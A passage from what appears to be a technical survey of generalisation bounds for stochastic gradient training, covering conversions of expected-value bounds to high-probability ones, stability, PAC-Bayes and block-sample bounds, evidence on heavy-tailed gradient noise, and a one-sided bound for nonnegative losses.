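| Clerico and colleagues | initial weights | in $[0,1]$ or sub-Gaussian | limited curvature, small steps | single draw |

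## When can an expected-value bound be turned into a high-probability one?

Several of the smallest bounds for SGLD, and most of the virtual-noise bounds for ordinary SGD, hold only on average over datasets. The simplest way to turn them into high-probability bounds is Markov's inequality, which requires a nonnegative quantity. But the generalisation gap can be negative, so large gaps of opposite sign can average to zero.

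In *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022) construct a case where the expected gap between population and training loss is exactly zero, but the actual gap is nearly always close to $+1/2$ or $-1/2$. The examples are long strings of bits, and the weights describe a way of dividing all possible strings into groups of $n$, the size of the training set. Training picks a random division in which the training set is one of the groups. The loss on a string is 0 if its group contains an even number of ones in total and 1 if the number is odd. All training examples therefore have the same loss, which is 0 on about half of the datasets and 1 on the rest, while the population loss is close to 1/2.

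Markov's inequality does apply to the squared gap. For losses in $[0,1]$, the known bounds on the mean squared gap have the form $(I(w;S)+c)/n$, where $c$ is a constant. In the running example, with 50,000 training images and a mutual information of 5,000 nats, the root-mean-square gap is at most about 0.32. At 95% confidence, the bound rises to $\sqrt{0.1/0.05}\approx1.4$, which is vacuous. The PAC-Bayes bound is 0.22 for a divergence of the same size.

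The population loss is also nonnegative for the usual losses, so if the expected training loss is $a$ and the expected gap is at most $\epsilon$, the trained model has a population loss of at most $(a+\epsilon)/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the running example, Li and colleagues obtain an expected-value bound of 0.004 for SGLD. If training always reached zero error, the population error would be at most 0.08 with 95% confidence. With an average training error of 5%, the bound would be a vacuous 1.08.

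### Moments in place of exponentials

In 2018 Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj kept the structure of the PAC-Bayes proof but used moments instead of exponentials. Suppose the loss has variance at most $\kappa$ at every fixed $w$. In the version that Alquier gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every posterior satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[\text{gap}(w)]\le\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\big(1+\chi^2(Q\|P)\big)}{n\,\delta}},\qquad 1+\chi^2(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\Big[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}(w)\Big)^2\Big].$$

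The change of measure is now the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb E_Q[\text{gap}]=\mathbb E_P\Big[\frac{dQ}{dP}\,\text{gap}\Big]\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2(Q\|P)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[\text{gap}^2]}.$$

The last factor does not involve $Q$. The mean of $\mathbb E_P[\text{gap}^2]$ over datasets is at most $\kappa/n$, so by Markov's inequality, $\mathbb E_P[\text{gap}^2] \le \kappa/(n\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument does not need a moment generating function, so it covers the log-normal and any other loss with finite variance.

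The $\chi^2$ term loosens the bound more than the factor $1/\sqrt\delta$ does. For Gaussians with equal covariance, $1+\chi^2$ equals $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. In the running example with $\kappa=1$, the bound is about $10^{2170}$, and it falls below 1 only when the KL divergence is below 3.9 nats. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that the KL divergence never exceeds $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, while no inequality in the other direction is possible. Supermartingale methods avoid both the $\chi^2$ term and the $1/\sqrt\delta$ factor for some heavy-tailed losses.

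Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also list a smaller variant with $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ in place of $1+\chi^2$, but it does not follow from bounded variance alone. Suppose there are 10,000 models and 100 training examples, and each model's loss on each example is independently 0 with probability one in a million and 1 otherwise. Training picks a model with loss 0 on at least one training example if such a model exists, which happens on 63% of datasets. The gap is then about 0.01. At $\delta=0.05$ with a uniform prior, this exceeds the variant's bound of 0.0045 but not the original bound of 0.045.

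### Stable algorithms

Bounds on all the moments of a quantity $X$ can restore the logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$. Write $\|X\|_p=(\mathbb E|X|^p)^{1/p}$. By Markov's inequality for $|X|^p$, $|X|$ exceeds $\delta^{-1/p}\|X\|_p$ with probability at most $\delta$. When $p=\ln(1/\delta)$, the factor $\delta^{-1/p}$ equals $e$. So if $\|X\|_p$ grows in proportion to $p$, the bound on $|X|$ grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$.

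Uniformly stable algorithms have such moments, and the proof requires no prior. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes its loss on any example by at most $\tau$. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff used this condition in 2002 to prove a high-probability bound that is useful only when $\tau$ is close to $1/n$. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) relaxed that requirement and showed that the mean squared gap is of order $\tau^2+1/n$, which suggested that a high-probability bound might also be linear in $\tau$. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2019) proved such a bound with extra logarithms. *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) simplified the proof and removed one logarithm,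 and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the other.

The last two proofs write $n$ times the gap, up to a small error, as a sum of one term per example. The term for example $i$ compares the population loss with the loss on that example, for a model trained with a fresh example in its place. Its average over example $i$ is zero, and changing any other example moves it only by an amount of order $\tau$. Part of each term depends only on its own example, and these parts add up like ordinary sampling error. The interactions between examples are harder to control. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy group the examples at about $\log_2 n$ scales, which is where their factor $\ln n$ comes from. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen instead bound an exponential moment directly for examples that are random signs, then extend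 the result to general data by pairing every example with an independent copy. For losses in $[0,1]$ and every $p\ge2$, they obtain

$$\|\text{gap}\|_p\le33\,p\,\tau+\sqrt{2p/n}.$$

The table evaluates each bound at $n=50{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\tau=1/\sqrt n\approx0.0045$, with all unstated constants set to 1.

| Result | Order of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | $(\sqrt n\,\tau+1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 1.74 |
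| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | $(\sqrt\tau+1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 0.12 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | $\tau\ln n\,\ln(n/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.68 |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | $\tau\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.15 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | $\tau\ln(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.02 |

Liu and Lu have constructed stable algorithms whose gap is of order $\tau+1/\sqrt n$ with constant probability, so at a fixed confidence level only the constants in the last row can be improved. Including the factors of 33 and $e$ raises the last bound from 0.02 to 1.23. At $\tau=1/n$ the bound with these factors is 0.035, while the 2002 argument, with its own constants, gives 0.016.

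Li and colleagues point out that this route converts expected-value bounds for SGLD. Changing one example moves the posterior by a small KL divergence, which limits the change in average loss by Pinsker's inequality. For the running example with full gradients, and with every example's gradient at most 1 in length, the divergence between the two posteriors is at most $8\times10^{-6}$ nats, so $\tau=0.002$ and the expected gap is at most 0.002. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's inequality converts this into a 95% bound of 0.57, well above the 0.22 from PAC-Bayes with a data-free prior path. The conversion improves the rate in $n$ but doesn't give a smaller bound at this sample size.

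These theorems assume a bounded loss, so they do not apply to heavy-tailed losses. Gradient noise affects the bounds only through $\tau$. However, the stability condition must hold for every possible dataset and test example, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions can be too strong a requirement for large non-convex models.

### Training several times

A developer with enough data can raise the confidence by changing the procedure. Suppose she splits the 50,000 examples into five training sets of 8,000 and a held-out set of 10,000, trains one model on each training set and keeps the one with the smallest held-out loss. By Markov's inequality, each model's population loss is at most twice its expected value with probability at least 1/2. The five runs are independent, so all five exceed this value with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. For a loss in $[0,1]$, Hoeffding's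 inequality keeps all five held-out averages within 0.018 of the population losses, except with probability 1.9%. With 95% confidence, the chosen model's population loss is therefore at most twice the expected loss of a run on 8,000 examples, plus 0.035.

The number of runs grows only like $\log_2(1/\delta)$, but each run needs fresh data, because new seeds on the same dataset don't protect against an unrepresentative dataset. The held-out average also certifies the chosen model directly, to within 0.018, so the expected-value bound adds little after training. It is more useful beforehand, for predicting how well the procedure will do.

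### From the average run to one run

Single-draw bounds cover one training run instead of the average run, with the log-ratio at the drawn weights in place of the KL divergence. The key step is

$$\mathbb E_S\,\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(w)-\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}(w)}\le\mathbb E_S\,\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(w)}.$$

Markov's inequality then gives the bound, which still depends on the confidence level through $\ln(1/\delta)$. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive single-draw versions of almost all their PAC-Bayes bounds this way. To choose $\lambda$, they group the outcomes by the log-ratio instead of the divergence.

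The log-ratio barely varies for the Gaussian posterior in the running example, but for other posteriors it may have a heavy tail over training runs. If the developer knows only that its mean is 5,000 nats, then by Markov's inequality the log-ratio could still reach about 100,000 nats on 5% of runs, and the bound would be vacuous on those runs. A single-draw guarantee therefore depends on the log-ratio's whole distribution, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound uses only the mean.

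*Smoothness-based derandomisation* takes another route, by moving from random weights to their mean. If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality makes the mean at least as good as the average draw. Otherwise the analyst must add the familiar penalty, the gap at the mean minus the average gap. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* limits this penalty for all Gaussian posteriors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means within distance $R$ of the origin. With high probability it is at most

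$$\frac{2cR\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{b^2J+\ell^2H}+8\sigma^2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J$ measures how steeply the network's outputs change with the weights on the training data, and $H$ measures how strongly they curve. The constants $\ell$ and $b$ bound the slope and curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and $\sigma^2B$ bounds the difference between the loss at the mean and the average loss under the noise. If $\sigma^2B=1$, the last term is 0.11 in the running example. The first term contains an unspecified constant $c$, so the formula cannot be used to certify a network. The formula does show that, for fixed noise and bounded flatness terms, the penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows only with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. An earlier conversion by Banerjee and colleagues, based on classification margins, leaves a residual that more data does not remove.

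The theorem replaces the uniform sub-Gaussian assumption with another exponential condition, which requires the prior average of $\exp(\lambda^2\ell^2a_w^2/(2n))$ to be finite. Here $a_w$ is the largest output, over all inputs, of the network with weights $w$. With a Gaussian prior and a small enough $\lambda$, this condition holds if the outputs grow at most linearly with the weights. It fails if they grow faster, as in a deep network with unbounded activations and a Gaussian prior on every layer.

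### Block-sample bounds

Some expected-value bounds have no comparable high-probability version. Frey and colleagues divide the dataset into $J$ blocks of $m$ examples. Let $Q_j$ be the distribution of the trained weights given only block $j$, averaged over all the other examples. For losses in $[0,1]$ their argument gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\le\sqrt{\frac1{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_j\|P)}.$$

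The paper has $4n$ where it should have $2n$ because it misstates the constant in Pinsker's inequality. A single block covering the whole dataset gives the ordinary expected-value bound. Smaller blocks can give a much tighter bound because the averaging spreads out the weights.

Estimating a Gaussian mean shows how much better. The examples are draws from $\mathcal N(\mu,1)$, training outputs their average, and the loss is the squared distance from a new draw, capped at 1. Training is deterministic and its output varies continuously with the data, so the ordinary divergence is infinite for every prior, as it is for SGD from a fixed start. Given only one block, the other $n-m$ examples leave the average with a Gaussian distribution of variance $(n-m)/n^2$. Under the prior $\mathcal N(\mu,(n-m)/n^2)$, each block has an expected divergence of $m/(2(n-m))$, and the bound is

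$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\le\frac1{2\sqrt{n-m}}.$$

For 50,000 examples this is 0.0022 with blocks of one example and 0.0032 with two blocks of 25,000. The prior may contain the unknown mean $\mu$, because $\mu$ does not depend on the dataset.

The proof applies the change of measure to one block at a time. This works for the expected gap because it is an average of block contributions, each of which depends only on how the weights relate to that block. But the probability of a large gap depends on how the weights relate to all the blocks jointly, and the divergences for the individual blocks do not determine this.

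Frey and colleagues use this to prove an impossibility theorem, with an algorithm that fails rarely but badly. There are $K=3n\ln n$ equally likely examples, and the weights are a table that assigns each of them a loss of 0 or 1. On most datasets, training outputs a table of zeros, so the training and population losses are both zero. With probability $1/(n\ln n)$, the first block of the training set contains one of a few preselected combinations. Training then outputs a table with 0 for every example in the other blocks and 1 for everything else, so the model has memorised nearly all of its training set.

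For $n=50{,}000$ and $m=1$, the failure occurs on about one dataset in 540,000, and the gap is then about 0.97. The sum of the block divergences is at most about 3.3 nats on average, so the block-sample bound is 0.006, which correctly bounds the average gap. But a high-probability bound of the form $A_n+B_n\ln(1/\delta)$, with $A_n$ going to zero, would have to cover the bad datasets, where the gap is close to 1, when the failure probability $\delta$ is just below $1/(n\ln n)$. So $B_n$ could not shrink faster than about $1/\ln n$, although the block-sample bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If $A_n$ were zero, $B_n$ would have to be at least 0.07 in this example. The theorem does not rule out a bound that grows like $1/\delta$.

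Ordinary PAC-Bayes works well for the same algorithm. With the prior that Frey and colleagues use, the full divergence is almost zero on a good dataset, and the high-probability bound is about 0.01. On a bad dataset, the table identifies nearly all the training examples, the divergence exceeds 200,000 nats, and the bound is rightly vacuous. The block divergences add up to only about 14 nats, even when evaluated for the bad first block rather than averaged over datasets, so the failure cannot be detected from them. The theorem covers blocks whose share of the dataset tends to zero, and leaves open cases such as two equal halves.

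The bit-string example of Harutyunyan and colleagues rules out high-probability bounds based on single examples. The weights are independent of each individual training example, so every single-example divergence is zero. Information about pairs of examples can bound the mean of the squared gap, because the squared gap is a sum over pairs. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove such bounds, and Markov's inequality turns them into high-probability bounds that grow as a power of $1/\delta$.

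### Losses with infinite variance

Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, prove an expected-value bound for losses that have a mean but no variance. Let the centred loss satisfy $(\mathbb E_z|\ell(w,z)-L(w)|^q)^{1/q}\le M_q$ at every fixed $w$, for some $q$ between 1 and 2, and set $\alpha=q/(q-1)$. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the tail index of α-stable noise. Then

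$$\big|\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\big|\le2^{1/q}\,n^{-1/\alpha}\,M_q\,V_\alpha,\qquad V_\alpha=\mathbb E_{w\sim\bar Q}\Big[\Big(\mathbb E_S\Big|\frac{dQ}{d\bar Q}(w)-1\Big|^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big],$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the posterior over datasets. The proof uses Hölder's inequality in the way that Alquier and Guedj's uses Cauchy–Schwarz. With $q=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and for 50,000 examples the factor in front of $M_qV_\alpha$ is 0.043.

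As with the $\chi^2$ divergence, the dependence term can be very large. If training deterministically picks one of $N$ equally likely models, $V_3$ is about $N^{2/3}$, so the bound exceeds $M_q$ when $N$ is greater than about 110.

Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues bound the expected gap and leave high-probability guarantees to PAC-Bayes, but a weak high-probability bound follows from their argument. Applying Hölder's inequality to the absolute gap replaces $V_\alpha$ by $1+V_\alpha$. Markov's inequality then bounds the gap of a single run in both directions, with an extra factor of $1/\delta$.

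No two-sided bound can reduce that factor to $\ln(1/\delta)$, even for weights fixed in advance. Consider a loss that exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-1.5}$ for $x\ge1$. With 50,000 examples, the training loss exceeds the population loss by more than 1 with probability about 0.0045, and by more than 100 with probability about $4.5\times10^{-6}$, usually because of a single very large loss. The bound must therefore grow 100-fold when the failure probability falls by a factor of 1,000, but a bound proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$ would only slightly more than double.

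## Is the noise in real training sub-Gaussian?

At fixed weights, the gradient noise is sub-Gaussian because a finite training set has only finitely many possible mini-batches, so the noise is bounded. It is more useful to ask how large the sub-Gaussian parameter $s$ is compared with the standard deviation. The two are equal for Gaussian noise.

They can also be far apart. Suppose that, for some weight, one of 50,000 examples has a gradient of size $G$ and all the others have gradient zero. A mini-batch of one example then gives $G$ with probability $p=1/50{,}000$ and zero otherwise. The standard deviation is about $0.0045\,G$, while the smallest valid parameter is

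$$s=G\sqrt{\frac{1-2p}{2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}}\approx0.21\,G,$$

which is 48 times as large. If mini-batches of $b$ examples draw with replacement, both numbers shrink by $\sqrt b$ and the ratio stays at 48.

Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, also stress that knowing the noise is bounded is of little use by itself, because guarantees depend on the scale of the noise. Their theorems need one constant that covers every step of training, and a bound that holds at one set of weights may fail at the next. If each step draws fresh examples from an unlimited source, the stochastic gradient's deviation from the population gradient may be unbounded.

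### The first measurements

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that gradient noise is α-stable. The tails of such a variable fall like $x^{-\alpha}$, and its variance is infinite whenever the tail index $\alpha$ is below 2. At $\alpha=2$ it is Gaussian. The sum of $K_1$ independent copies is typically $K_1^{1/\alpha}$ times as large as one copy, which suggests a way to estimate $\alpha$. At fixed weights, Şimşekli and colleagues computed the noise of every mini-batch, joined all the coordinates of all these vectors into one long list, and cut the list into blocks of $K_1$. They then compared the block sums $Y_i$ with the single values $X_i$:

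$$\frac1{\hat\alpha}=\frac{1}{\ln K_1}\Big(\text{average of }\ln|Y_i|-\text{average of }\ln|X_i|\Big).$$

With mini-batches of 500, the estimate was 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks on the CIFAR-10 images. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it settled at 1.0 to 1.1 once the networks were wide enough to perform well. Larger mini-batches did not raise the estimate for fully connected networks.

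In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) used another method and reached a different result. Every 100 steps they froze the weights, drew 1,000 mini-batches, projected each noise vector onto 1,000 random directions and ran two standard normality tests on the projections in each direction. For the image classifier ResNet18 with mini-batches of 4,096, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training. With mini-batches of 256 it looked Gaussian only early on, and with mini-batches of 32 it never did.

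This pattern is hard to reconcile with infinite variance. An average of independent α-stable variables is α-stable with the same index, so noise that was α-stable at batch size 32 could not become Gaussian at 4,096. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also found more Gaussian noise at larger batch sizes and attributed the heavy tails to batches that were too small.

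Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, measured the length of the noise vector instead of its coordinates. At initialisation, the lengths were well concentrated for ResNet50 on ImageNet but widely spread for BERT on Wikipedia and books. The estimated variance settled for ResNet50 but had not settled for BERT near $10^7$ samples. They did not conclude that the true variance must be infinite, and noted that a finite variance could still be too large to be useful.

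Another experiment varied both the data and the architecture to try to separate their effects. BERT gave heavy-tailed noise on both Wikipedia text and synthetic Gaussian inputs. A version without self-attention gave heavy-tailed noise on Wikipedia but Gaussian noise on Gaussian inputs. So the text and the attention layers were each enough to produce heavy tails.

### Recent language models

*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) gives the most direct recent measurement. Zhang and Lin applied the estimator of Şimşekli and colleagues separately to the weight matrices of a 287-million-parameter language model, using 32 mini-batches of 256 token sequences at each of eight checkpoints. The attention matrices had tail indices near 2, the Gaussian value. The output matrices of the feed-forward blocks had indices between about 1.18 and 1.27. A convolutional network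 on CIFAR images, with mini-batches of 500, gave 1.12 to 1.25, close to the 2019 figures.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also reports heavy-tailed noise across mini-batches for nanoGPT, a small language model, on the C4 web-text dataset. The noise grew roughly in proportion to the size of the gradient.

Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, offer indirect evidence. They trained a 70-million-parameter language model on the FineWeb-Edu dataset in batches of 512 sequences, using optimisers that differ in the norm used to limit each step. If the noise has finite moments only up to order $p$, their theory suggests that performance should improve until the norm's parameter $r$ reaches about $p/(p-1)$, then level off or get worse. Perplexity (lower is better) fell from 40.2 at $r=2$ to 34.5 at $r=3$ and 33.0 at $r=8$, which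 they describe as consistent with $p\approx1.5$.

The perplexities are weak evidence about tails, because an optimiser can do better for other reasons. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) cites experiments by Frederik Kunstner and colleagues in which the Adam optimiser still beat SGD with full batches, where there is no gradient noise.

### Why the measurements disagree

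Much of the disagreement comes from what goes into the sample. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, held the weights of LeNet, a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters, fixed at their random initial values and computed 5,000 mini-batch gradients on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100. They then sliced the same data in two ways. Across all the weights in one mini-batch, a power law passed the test for 81.8% of mini-batches and a Gaussian for 0.3%. Across mini-batches for one weight, a Gaussian passed for 66.8% of the weights and a power law for none. (The text of the paper states the rule for p-values backwards, but the reported rates fit the usual rule.)

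In the theorems, gradient noise means only the variation across mini-batches. The spread across weights arises mostly because some weights have much noisier gradients than others. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) found that within a fully connected layer, the noise variance of a weight grows roughly as the curvature in that weight raised to a power between 1 and 2. So if curvature varies by a factor of 1,000, the standard deviation of the noise varies by a factor of about 30 to 1,000.

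Such differences can bias the 2019 estimator. With 10,000 weights and 100 mini-batches, the list has a million entries and $K_1=1{,}000$. Suppose the entries are independent Gaussians, but those for one weight in 100, evenly spread through the list, have a standard deviation 100 times that of the others. The typical block sum is then much larger than $\sqrt{K_1}$ times the typical entry, so the estimate is about 1.21 instead of 2.

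Correlation has the same effect. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.1 within each block, the estimate is about 1.20. Panigrahi and colleagues had raised the general objection that the estimator is valid for independent, identically distributed α-stable values, but the coordinates of gradient noise are not independent. Neither distortion depends much on the batch size, because a larger batch shrinks all the noise by the same factor. A constant index across batch sizes is therefore not evidence for α-stable noise over Gaussian noise with unequal variances or correlated coordinates.

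This may also explain part of Zhang and Lin's result. In their language model, the matrices with low indices are those whose inputs have passed through a squared ReLU and so are never negative. For each token, the gradients of all the weights leading to the same output then share a sign, which tends to make neighbouring entries in the list positively correlated. This explanation is a guess, and genuine heavy tails in those matrices would also give low indices. Zhang and Lin call the estimates descriptive.

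The tests that favour Gaussian noise have limits. A random direction mixes all the weights, so the projected noise can look Gaussian even if the noise in single weights does not. A sample of 1,000 mini-batches also gives little information about events with a probability of one in a million. The test used by Xie and colleagues rejected a Gaussian for about a third of the weights, whereas a 5% test should reject only about one true Gaussian in 20. Even if a power law is ruled out for the noise in those weights, the noise may not be sub-Gaussian. Log-normal noise, for example, is not sub-Gaussian and does not follow a power law. Tong and colleagues cite reports that gradient magnitudes inside networks are nearly log-normal, although those reports did not measure gradient noise.

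*Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) points out that in text, a few tokens are very common and most are rare. If a token occurs in one mini-batch in 1,000, the gradient for its input embedding is zero in the other 999. If the nonzero gradient is constant, the sub-Gaussian parameter of the noise is 8.5 times its standard deviation. The noise is bounded, but a modest sample could easily make it look heavy-tailed, or miss the token altogether.

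Pooling noise from different stages of training also combines noise of different scales. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT's noise became more concentrated during training, while ResNet50's hardly changed. A mixture of early and late noise can have a wide spread even if the noise at each stage is close to Gaussian.

The meaning of "heavy-tailed" varies between papers. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Blanchet, Glynn and Yang, 2026) reserves the term for infinite variance, which excludes the log-normal. The evidence for infinite variance in image classifiers is poor once the pooling problem is taken into account. The question is more open for language models. The measurements don't give the ratio of $s$ to the standard deviation in either case.

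### How SGD can make the weights heavy-tailed

Even if the noise is well behaved at any fixed weights, the weights themselves can develop heavy tails. Mert Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can come from the dynamics of SGD. The simplest case, which *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) works through, is linear regression with one weight and one fresh example per step:

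$$w_{k+1}=(1-\eta X_k^2)\,w_k-\eta X_kY_k,$$

where $X_k$ and $Y_k$ are independent standard Gaussians. At fixed $w$, the gradient is sub-exponential, so all its moments are finite. But each step multiplies the current weight by a random factor. Most factors shrink it, but if $\eta X_k^2$ exceeds 2, the step overshoots the minimum and ends further away. Several such steps close together can carry the weight very far, and the gradient noise grows along with it.

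In the long run the tail of the weight falls like $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the positive solution of

$$\mathbb E\,\big|1-\eta X^2\big|^{\alpha}=1.$$

At $\eta=0.5$ the solution is $\alpha \approx 2.90$, so the variance is finite but the third moment is not. Raising the step size to $2/3$ lowers $\alpha$ to exactly 2, where the variance becomes infinite. Lowering the step size to 0.1 raises $\alpha$ to about 17. Averaging over mini-batches of 10 at $\eta=0.5$ raises it to about 23, because large factors become much rarer.

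The same thing can happen with a finite dataset, as long as some examples have $\eta X^2>2$ and the factors shrink the weight on average. The noise at each fixed $w$ is then bounded, but no single bound covers all the weights that training might reach. From a fixed start, the weights stay bounded after any given number of steps, so the power law describes only the long-run distribution.

*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) derives a power-law distribution of the weights in continuous time from Gaussian noise whose variance grows with the squared distance from the minimum. In nanoGPT, the noise grows with the gradient, which is at least compatible with this mechanism. Zhang and Lin saw a similar trend overall, though the noise stayed nearly constant for some groups of weights.

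If the weights had infinite variance, their divergence from any Gaussian prior would again be infinite, but their tail is no easier to measure than the tail of the noise. In the regression example at $\eta=0.5$, a likelihood-ratio test on ten million simulated steps could not rule out a log-normal tail, even though the theory gives a power law.

### The tails of the loss

All these measurements concern gradients or weights, but the standard PAC-Bayes proof requires an assumption about the loss, which can behave quite differently. For example, suppose a regression problem has label noise from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls like $x^{-3}$. With bounded inputs, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the prediction error, so it has finite variance. The loss is the square of that error, so its tail falls like $x^{-1.5}$ and its variance is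 infinite.

The cross-entropy loss $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for the right answer, is unbounded, but its gradient with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt2$. The gradient with respect to the weights can still be large, because it also depends on how strongly the weights affect the logits.

For images with pixel values in a fixed range, a network with continuous activations has bounded outputs at any fixed weights, so its cross-entropy is bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian. The size of $s$ is again the problem, because it grows with the weights and no single bound on it holds for all weights under a Gaussian prior.

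Confidently wrong predictions make $s$ large even at ordinary weights. Suppose a ten-class classifier is wrong on 1% of examples, with a loss of 20 on each (a probability of about $2\times10^{-9}$ for the right class), and has almost no loss on the rest. The average loss is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 2.0, but the smallest valid $s$ is 6.5. Even if 6.5 were large enough for all other weights, the ideal bound in the running example would rise from 0.447 at $s=1$ to 2.9. Doubling the network's outputs would leave the error rate at 1% but roughly double both the loss on the misclassified examples and the bound.

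## Can the sub-Gaussian loss assumption be dropped while keeping the ordinary training loss?

The assumption can be dropped, at least for an upper bound on the population loss, if the loss is never negative, as with cross-entropy, squared error and most other common losses. An upper bound fails only when the training loss is too low, which happens when the sample misses some of the large losses. A finite moment limits how much of the population loss can come from rare large values, and so limits how much the sample can miss.

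As with the Pareto loss earlier, the one-sided proof needs only the average of $e^{-\lambda\ell}$, which is finite for any nonnegative loss. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) bases its assumption on the same one-sided condition.

### The one-sided proof

Let $m_p(w)=\mathbb E_z\,\ell(w,z)^p$ be the $p$-th moment of the loss at fixed weights, with $1<p\le2$. The proof needs one inequality, for every $x\ge0$:

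$$e^{-x}\le1-x+\frac{x^p}{p}.$$

Both sides equal 1 at $x=0$, so it is enough to show that the right side minus the left never decreases. Its derivative is $x^{p-1}-1+e^{-x}$. This is nonnegative for $x\le1$ because $x^{p-1}\ge x$ and $e^{-x}\ge1-x$, and for $x\ge1$ because $x^{p-1}\ge1$. The argument comes from *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026), which credits the inequality to *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia et al., 2025).

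Now set $x=\lambda\,\ell(w,z)$ and average over a fresh example. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the loss on a single example, so it plays the role of $\lambda/n$ in the earlier proof. Since $1+u\le e^u$,

$$\mathbb E_z\,e^{-\lambda\ell(w,z)}\;\le\;1-\lambda L(w)+\frac{\lambda^p}{p}m_p(w)\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\lambda L(w)+\frac{\lambda^p}{p}m_p(w)\Big).$$

Moving everything to the left and multiplying over the $n$ independent examples gives

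$$\mathbb E_S\exp\Big(n\lambda\,\text{gap}(w)-\frac{n\lambda^p}{p}m_p(w)\Big)\le1.$$

The rest is the standard proof. Average over the prior, apply Markov's inequality, and use the change of measure with $h(w)$ equal to the whole exponent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior then satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[\text{gap}(w)]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n\lambda}+\frac{\lambda^{p-1}}{p}M,\qquad M=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,m_p(w).$$

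The moment stays inside the exponent until the change of measure, so the bound contains its average over the posterior rather than its largest value over all weights. The sub-Gaussian assumption fails for squared error in linear regression with Gaussian inputs and label noise. There, $m_2(w)=3L(w)^2$, which is unbounded over $w$ but has a finite average under any Gaussian posterior. A posterior with heavy enough tails would make $M$ infinite.

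As in the sub-Gaussian proof, training affects the bound only through the posterior. For SGLD, the path-sum estimates of the divergence can be used in this bound unchanged, so a finite $M$ can replace Mou and colleagues' sub-Gaussian condition on the loss. The same replacement works in expectation and in one direction in the virtual-noise bounds for ordinary SGD. A single-draw bound uses the log-ratio and $m_p(w)$ at the drawn weights in place of the divergence and $M$.

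### How large the bound is

The best $\lambda$ is $\big(\frac{pA}{(p-1)M}\big)^{1/p}$, where $A=(\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac1\delta)/n$, and it gives

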